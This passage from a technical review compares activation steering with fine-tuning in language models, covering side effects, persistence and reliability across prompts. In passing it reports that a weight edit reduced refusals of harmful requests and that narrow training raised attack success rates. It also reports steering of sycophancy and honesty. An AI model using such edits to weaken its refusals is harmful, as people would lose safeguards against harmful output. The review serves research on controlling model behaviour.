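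Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, repeated the test on three models. At the highest strength they tried, hallucination scores were still 70.0, 77.3 and 94.6, and sycophancy scores ranged from 27.9 to 76.4. Fine-tuning without the vector gave scores between 89 and 100. They steered at only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at all of them, which may partly explain why the hallucination results differed. The training data also differed.

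The hallucination vector also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. After Qwen 2.5 7B trained on the hallucination data alone, 72.3% of the attacks in one safety test succeeded. With the vector applied at full strength during training, 4.4% succeeded, a much larger change than the one in hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that the vector mostly counteracted the data's damage to refusals. If so, the vector and the training shared a component, but it was not mainly hallucination.

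Reinforcement learning (RL) produced the worst failure. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic word problems with GRPO, and its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the evil vector, accuracy ended at 66.0% at a strength of 1 and 38.3% at a strength of 5, although a strength of 5 had worked well in supervised training. In RL the model learns from its own answers, so a vector that spoils those answers may also spoil the training data. This failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the two methods share a mechanism.

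### Training weights and an adapter together

In preventative steering, the vector is fixed and only the weights learn. Adila and colleagues instead train a LoRA and an activation adapter at the same time, and find that both begin by learning much the same thing. Their explanation uses the simplified layer $x + W_2F(x)$, with a linear adapter $S$ after it. Let $Y$, $F$ and $R$ be matrices with one column per training example, holding the layer's original output, its MLP features and its remaining error. If training minimises squared error and both changes start at zero, then after the first few small steps

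$$S \approx \alpha R Y^\top, \qquad \delta W \approx \alpha R F^\top$$

where $\alpha$ is a small constant. Both expressions begin with $R$, so both changes write into the directions in which the layer's output is wrong. If all the errors lay along one direction, both would at first write only along that direction. With more varied errors they could favour different ones, but in a Llama model training on Winogrande, the 50 main directions of the two changes were closely aligned at each of the three layers shown. Early in training, then, weights and activations compete to supply the same change.

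To separate them, Adila and colleagues remove from the adapter's output matrix everything that the LoRA could also write:

$$W_{\text{out}} \leftarrow (I - VV^\top)\,W_{\text{out}}$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the LoRA's output directions. If the LoRA writes along $(1, 0)$ and the adapter along $(3, 4)$, the constraint reduces the adapter's output to $(0, 4)$. The shifts from the LoRA and the adapter were strongly correlated without this constraint and nearly uncorrelated with it. The constraint is designed to produce that result, so the low correlation does not show that the two naturally play different roles.

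Accuracy is the better test. The LoRA and the adapter together train parameters equal to 0.79% of the full model's total, so the fair comparison is with a rank-16 LoRA, which trains 0.9%.

| Model | Task | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 16 | Adapter | Joint | Joint, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 31.8 | 31.2 | 31.3 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| | BoolQ | 84.7 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
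| | Winogrande | 57.0 | 64.3 | 52.4 | 56.9 | 59.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | GSM8K | 22.6 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 22.8 | 24.4 |
| | BoolQ | 84.7 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| | Winogrande | 51.4 | 51.8 | 50.8 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | GSM8K | 37.6 | 38.3 | 37.3 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| | BoolQ | 91.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| | Winogrande | 84.6 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.7 | 83.5 |

Adila and colleagues claim that joint training exceeds either method alone by up to 3.8%. That figure matches the gain over the rank-8 LoRA on BoolQ in the Llama model (88.5 against 84.7), but the rank-16 LoRA scores 88.4 there. Constrained joint training beats the rank-16 LoRA in five of the nine comparisons, never by more than 0.6 points. It ties in one and loses in three, including Winogrande on Llama, where it scores 59.3 against 64.3. LoRA results on Winogrande varied a lot between runs, so that 5-point loss may be partly due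 to chance. Across all nine comparisons, constrained joint training averages 0.4 points below the rank-16 LoRA.

The constraint seems to help joint training, raising accuracy in seven of the nine rows by up to 2.4 points. This fits the prediction that the two parts duplicate each other without it. The table offers little support for the stronger claim that an adapter gives a model something a somewhat larger LoRA can't.

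### Whether later training undoes steering

Developers can also steer first and train later. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* tests this order in five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers found a direction $d$ for brevity by contrasting prompts that ask for short answers with prompts that invite long ones. They then wrote it into the matrices that add to the residual stream:

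$$W' = W + a\,d\,d^\top W$$

This edit multiplies whatever each matrix already writes along $d$ by $1 + a$, so its effect varies with the input. Next, they fine-tuned all the weights, either on general instructions with example answers or by RL from human preferences. These are the average lengths of answers to prompts asking for a brief summary:

| | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Original models | 107.8 |
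| After steering | 60.7 |
| After steering and supervised fine-tuning | 68.6 |
| After steering and RL | 59.4 |

RL without steering gave 95.9 tokens, so most of the brevity that remained after RL came from the edit. The results of supervised training varied widely between models. SOLAR 10.7B returned to about its original length (128.2 tokens, compared with 126.5 before steering), while two Llama models gave even shorter answers. The researchers report no matching brevity test for supervised training without steering, so the training itself may have shortened those answers.

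They also made an edit that reduced refusals of harmful requests. RL left its effect almost intact, but supervised training on data in which about 0.1% of the answers were refusals restored much of the original behaviour. The effect of steering therefore seems to last until later training encourages the original behaviour, although the experiment didn't vary the number of refusals in the data.

Even where behaviour returned, the edit stayed in the weights. If $E$ is the edit and $U$ is the later change from fine-tuning, the share of the edit that training reverses is

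$$-\frac{\langle U, E\rangle}{\|E\|^2}$$

For an edit of $(10, 0)$ and a later change of $(-0.05, 3)$, this is 0.5%. It never exceeded 0.79% in any of the 20 runs. Fine-tuning changed the weights more along $d$ than along random directions, but the pattern of those changes was almost unrelated to the one that would have undone the edit.

This is the strongest evidence among these experiments of separate mechanisms in weight space. It doesn't show what happens in the activations, because changes elsewhere in the model could cancel the edit's effect on the residual stream without changing the edit itself. The researchers didn't trace how the behaviour came back or test whether steering along the same direction would remove it again.

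### Training towards a vector

Fine-tuning can also take a steering vector as its target. Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, computed honesty vectors for Llama 2 13B Chat from true and false statements and then trained the weights to turn the activations towards them. The loss at each chosen layer is proportional to

$$\frac{1 - \cos(h, v)}{2}$$

with a smaller cross-entropy term to keep the text fluent. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss doesn't fade as the model becomes sure of its answer. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.9999 while $h$ is still at right angles to $v$, the activation loss is at half its maximum.

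Ackerman compared this model with one trained only on the answer letters, training each until its loss on held-out data levelled off. Both did well on simple true-or-false questions. He then gave them 21 open-ended prompts that encouraged lying, such as a request to sell holidays at a resort with many complaints. Two AI judges rated the vector-trained model more honest than the original in 71% and 76% of cases, and less honest in 19% and 10%. They rated the letter-trained model more honest than the original in 33% and 38% of cases, and less honest in 24% and 14%, which is not a significant difference. Steering the original model while it ran had a somewhat smaller effect than training towards the vector, but that difference wasn't significant either.

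Training changed the weights of both models, so the location of the change can't explain why one did better in open-ended text. The training target is a more likely reason, and it may also explain the weak transfer from answer letters in the Llama 2 experiments. The vector's success as a target also suggests that steering and fine-tuning can share a mechanism when the loss is designed for it. But the two training runs differed in other ways. Ackerman's vectors came from prompts that also told the model to be honest or dishonest, information that the letter-trained model never received, and the runs changed different parts of each layer.

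## Side effects when both methods reach the same behaviour

Ackerman's two trained models both did well on simple true-or-false questions, but one was more honest than the other in open-ended text. A steered model and a fine-tuned model can likewise match on the measured behaviour and still differ in arithmetic, in another language or on a particular prompt. Researchers have to set both methods to the same strength before comparing these side effects.

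### Matching the target behaviour

As an invented example, a model shows a behaviour in 20% of its answers. Fine-tuning raises this to 80% and lowers accuracy on a general knowledge test by 2 points. Each unit of the steering multiplier $m$ multiplies the odds of the behaviour by four, and steering lowers accuracy by $0.75m^2$ points.

| | Behaviour | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 80% | 2 points |
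| Steered, $m = 1$ | 50% | 0.75 points |
| Steered, $m = 2$ | 80% | 3 points |
| Steered, $m = 3$ | 94% | 6.75 points |

At $m = 2$, where both methods produce the same behaviour, fine-tuning does one point less damage than steering. A researcher who tests only $m = 1$ will report that steering does less damage, and one who tests only $m = 3$ will report that it does more than three times as much as fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had done 4 points of damage, steering would be the better method at $m = 2$ but would still look worse at $m = 3$.

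Developers can also adjust the strength of fine-tuning, either by stopping training earlier or by multiplying the finished weight change by a constant, as Xu and colleagues did. The fairest comparison would therefore plot side effects against behaviour for both methods and avoid scores near the maximum, where large differences in the logits barely change the score.

Few studies come close to comparing side effects when both methods reach the same behaviour. Ostermann and colleagues summarise published views in a table that rates each method on eight criteria. Contrast vectors get a positive rating for reliability, specificity (changing only the intended behaviour) and reversibility, and a mixed one for generalisation. Ostermann and colleagues describe full fine-tuning as reliable on its target task but prone to making the model forget other abilities. They took no measurements of their own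 and call their ratings "indicative rather than definitive". Steering does worse in direct measurements than in these ratings.

### General ability

In an early check, Panickssery and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B Chat on MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge. They took ten questions from each of its 57 subjects, reduced each question to two options and recorded the average probability the model gave to the correct one. The unmodified model scored 0.63, and steering with multipliers of 1 and −1 gave scores from 0.57 to 0.65. They concluded that steering had no significant effect.

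The unmodified model scored 0.63, only 0.13 above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Subtracting the hallucination vector removed almost half of that margin, and subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the score to 0.58. These two changes, which are the ones developers are most likely to want, caused the largest losses. The test did not include a fine-tuned model.

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, applied CAA to the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct models. At a multiplier of 2, vectors built from a single example cut MMLU scores by 30.7% in the smaller model and 60.0% in the larger. With 89 examples, the smaller model's score rose by 3.7% and the larger model's fell by 8.4%, so averaging over more examples evidently removes much of the damage. Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models resist damage better,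 because their written answers stayed coherent at higher multipliers, but the MMLU results suggest the opposite.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) ran a more systematic test, applying CAA to seven behaviours in four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each combination of model, behaviour and steering direction, Raj chose the multiplier with the largest effect among those whose estimated drop in scores on three multiple-choice benchmarks stayed within a limit, then tested it on new questions.

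| Largest loss allowed | Cases where steering was possible, out of 56 | Cases that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

Whether a case passes the 1-point limit depends partly on sample size, because Raj requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy to stay above −1 point. If steering changed 3% of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 3% from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same, but the lower end would be about −1.2 points and the case would fail.

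The 3-point settings also harmed abilities that Raj had not protected. Accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic word problems fell by 10.2 points on average. Because each test had only 64 questions, the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Steering may harm long answers more because CAA acts on every token. If it added a 0.1% chance at each token of a mistake that made the answer wrong, about 10% of otherwise correct 100-token solutions would fail, but one-letter answers would hardly be affected.

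None of these three studies measured the same side effects in a fine-tuned model. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, did. They compared 23 methods, including LoRA and supervised fine-tuning, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat models. The target was to work a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions, and the training data for each concept were 72 pairs of responses with and without it. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. These are changes from the unmodified model on English prompts:

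| Model | Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| 2B | FLAS | 1.061 | 0.671 | 0.146 |
| 2B | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.173 | 0.685 | 0.096 |
| 2B | ReFT | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 |
| 2B | Difference of averages | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |
| 9B | LoRA | 0.819 | 0.187 | 0.105 |
| 9B | A-PSR | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 |
| 9B | Difference of averages | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 |

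In the smaller model, LoRA reaches nearly the same concept score as FLAS, a steering method in which a trained network computes the change to the activations from a description of the concept. But FLAS reduces relevance more than twice as much as LoRA does, and fluency five times as much. ReFT, which also changes activations, has smaller side effects than supervised fine-tuning at a similar concept score, though this comparison is looser because Yang and colleagues fine-tuned for fewer concepts to save computing time.

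In the larger model, A-PSR's gain in the concept is 72% larger than LoRA's, with almost the same side effects. A-PSR is the all-layer version of the method from *Steer Like the LLM*, which varies the steering strength from token to token. It has the advantage of also learning from a written instruction about the concept, which LoRA never receives. Still, one comparison favours changing weights and another favours changing activations, so where the change is made can't easily explain the results.

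Of these methods, the difference of averages is the closest to CAA, and it performed worst. In the larger model, it gained less of the concept than LoRA and lost more relevance and fluency. Side effects generally grew with steering strength, so raising the method's multiplier to match LoRA's concept gain would probably widen the gap in relevance and fluency. With only 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, however, it outperformed LoRA in that model, gaining 0.209 compared with LoRA's 0.095 on a score that combines all three ratings.

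ReFT and LoRA give the best-controlled comparison, because in the 2B model they had the same rank, layers, learning rate and training examples. ReFT made the concept appear more strongly than LoRA did, but it also reduced relevance more. Yang and colleagues tested each method at only one strength, so their results don't show which has the better trade-off.

Their main finding was that any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a written instruction also had a larger average side effect. The average covered eleven measures, including losses in knowledge, mathematics and resistance to harmful requests. The result held for over 99.8% of a million random weightings of these measures.

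### Effects on other behaviours

Steering a model towards one behaviour also changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering towards each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models, and found that these side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering towards behaviour A could strengthen B even though steering towards B weakened A.

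The difference between a behaviour's contrast vector $v$ and its direction of greatest sensitivity $g$ can account for this. With invented numbers, take $v_A = (1, 0)$, $g_A = (1, -2)$, $v_B = (1, 1)$ and $g_B = (1, 0)$. Each vector strengthens its own behaviour, since $g_A \cdot v_A$ and $g_B \cdot v_B$ are both 1. The cross-effects have opposite signs:

$$g_B \cdot v_A = 1, \qquad g_A \cdot v_B = 1 - 2 = -1$$

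The cosine similarity of the two contrast vectors is 0.71 in either order, so it can't predict an asymmetric effect. In Raj's experiments, similarity between vectors only weakly predicted how steering one behaviour changed another, with a rank correlation of 0.29 over 1,176 measurements. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* made better predictions by using ordinary unsteered text to estimate how later layers transform the vector, then checking which behaviours the transformed vector pointed towards.

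Fine-tuning also has cross-effects, the best known being emergent misalignment. Neither study fine-tuned models towards the same behaviours, so their results don't show which method's effects spread further.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Hao and colleagues computed their vectors from Anthropic's multiple-choice questions, then wrote 540 new questions like those real users might ask about nine traits, such as honesty and power-seeking. On held-out questions from the original dataset, a moderate multiplier increased the desired answers. On the new questions, they saw no obvious effect in either model.

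Their combined score may hide some of the side effect, though, because it multiplies a rating for the behaviour by a rating for coherence. If the behaviour rating rose from 5 to 6 while coherence fell from 9 to 7.5, the product would stay at 45 and show neither change.

Raj found that sycophancy vectors computed from questions about politics partly transferred to questions about language research, and vice versa. Sycophancy moved in the intended direction in 14 of 16 combinations of model, topic and direction. Where the original effect was clear, the median transferred effect was 46.5% as large. In written answers, sycophancy rose and fell with the vector as intended, but hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4 whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. This may be because any strong steering makes a model less accurate, and a judge looking for hallucination counts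 the errors.

Again, neither study includes a fine-tuned model. Yang and colleagues do include one, and they test methods trained in English on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the smaller model, LoRA and FLAS have nearly equal concept gains in English (1.078 and 1.061), but in the other languages LoRA's gain rises to 1.120 while FLAS's falls to 0.465.

In the larger model, LoRA's trained weights still express the concept in the other languages, but the answers lose more relevance than with A-PSR. The losses are similar in English, at 0.187 for LoRA and 0.198 for A-PSR, but in the other languages they rise to 0.510 and 0.270. For most methods in the study, the concept carried over to other languages better than the quality of the answers did, so a developer who checked only the target behaviour would have missed the loss of relevance.

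Contrastive weight arithmetic subtracts the weights of one fine-tuned copy of a model from those of a copy fine-tuned towards the opposite behaviour. In Fierro and Roger (2025), this often generalised further than activation steering. Both methods use a contrast, so the contrast alone can't explain this advantage. The subtraction may also reduce side effects, because it would cancel any loss of ability that both copies shared, whereas ordinary fine-tuning keeps it.

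But the comparison still varies how the change is found as well as where it is made. Fierro and Roger use gradient descent to find the two weight changes they subtract, while a contrast vector comes from averaging activations. Subtracting two trained steering vectors, one trained towards the behaviour and one towards its opposite, would separate these factors.

### Consistency from one input to the next

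Two methods can have the same average effect but very different effects on individual prompts. Suppose the desired answer starts at a probability of 0.50 on every prompt. One method raises it to 0.70 on all of them. The other raises it to 0.85 on 80% of prompts and lowers it to 0.10 on the rest. Both average 0.70, but a developer would much prefer the first method.

Contrast vectors can also have unintended effects. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that Tan and colleagues found that irrelevant biases account for a substantial part of steering's effect on individual inputs, and that some concepts are "anti-steerable", meaning that the vector has the reverse effect. When Panickssery and colleagues added the sycophancy vector to Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the letter for the sycophantic answer fell from 0.63 to 0.60. Subtracting the vector lowered it even more, to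 0.56, so the result only partly resembles anti-steerability.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted the prompts on which steering failed to make the target the model's top prediction. In the most common type of failure, the prompt's activations pointed away from the steering direction. This type made up between 30% and 90% of failures, depending on the family of concepts being steered. The paper interprets this as the model not encoding the concept for those prompts, but they might also start further from the target and need stronger steering. Another 10–27% of failures came from prompts where the model was so sensitive to small disturbances that steering had no orderly effect.

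*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers several hypotheses for this unreliability. The required strength may differ between prompts, so one multiplier is too weak for some and too strong for others. The vector may be entangled with other features, or the geometry of the activations may change with the context. Adding a constant vector may also be too simple a function to produce the behaviour. To first order, adding a vector $v$ with multiplier $m$ changes the logit gap on input $x$ by $m\,g(x) \cdot v$, where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the gap with respect to the activations. If $g(x)$ points against $v$ on some inputs, steering has the opposite effect there, and a larger multiplier strengthens that effect.

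Cross-entropy training should correct such cases, at least on the training questions. In the example, the questions at 0.10 have an error of 0.90 and those at 0.85 an error of 0.15, so each failing question has six times as much influence on the weight update, other things being equal. CAA has no such correction. Fine-tuning should therefore be more even on inputs like its training data, though this is inferred from the loss function rather than measured. To test it, a study would have to match the average effect of the two methods and then compare them prompt by prompt.

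### Pushing on every token

CAA adds the same vector at every token of a reply, even when the reply is about long division and the behaviour is irrelevant. Fine-tuning can be more selective. A rank-one weight change shifts a layer's output in proportion to $a \cdot h$, where $h$ is the layer's input and $a$ is a learned vector, so the shift can be large when a user asks for flattery and close to zero during arithmetic.

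However, training on a narrow dataset doesn't require this selectivity, and the traces that Minder and colleagues found on unrelated text suggest that models often fail to learn it. Mixing ordinary text into the training data encourages selectivity, but CAA's simple average has no equivalent remedy.

Steering's side effects can instead be reduced by stopping early. Panickssery and colleagues suggested that steering fewer tokens might give a better trade-off, and *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) tested this on OLMo 3 7B with harmful requests and a harder version of MMLU. Steering only a short stretch, starting at the last token of the prompt, kept most of the control and preserved more of the model's general ability than steering throughout. In one example, the researchers steered only that last token, and the model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering.

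This treatment suits refusal because the first word largely determines the rest of the answer. A tendency to invent facts can appear anywhere in an answer, so changing it may require steering for longer. Developers could also switch a LoRA off after the first few tokens. Adila and colleagues, whose adapters nearly matched fine-tuning's accuracy, acknowledge that they did not study side effects comprehensively.
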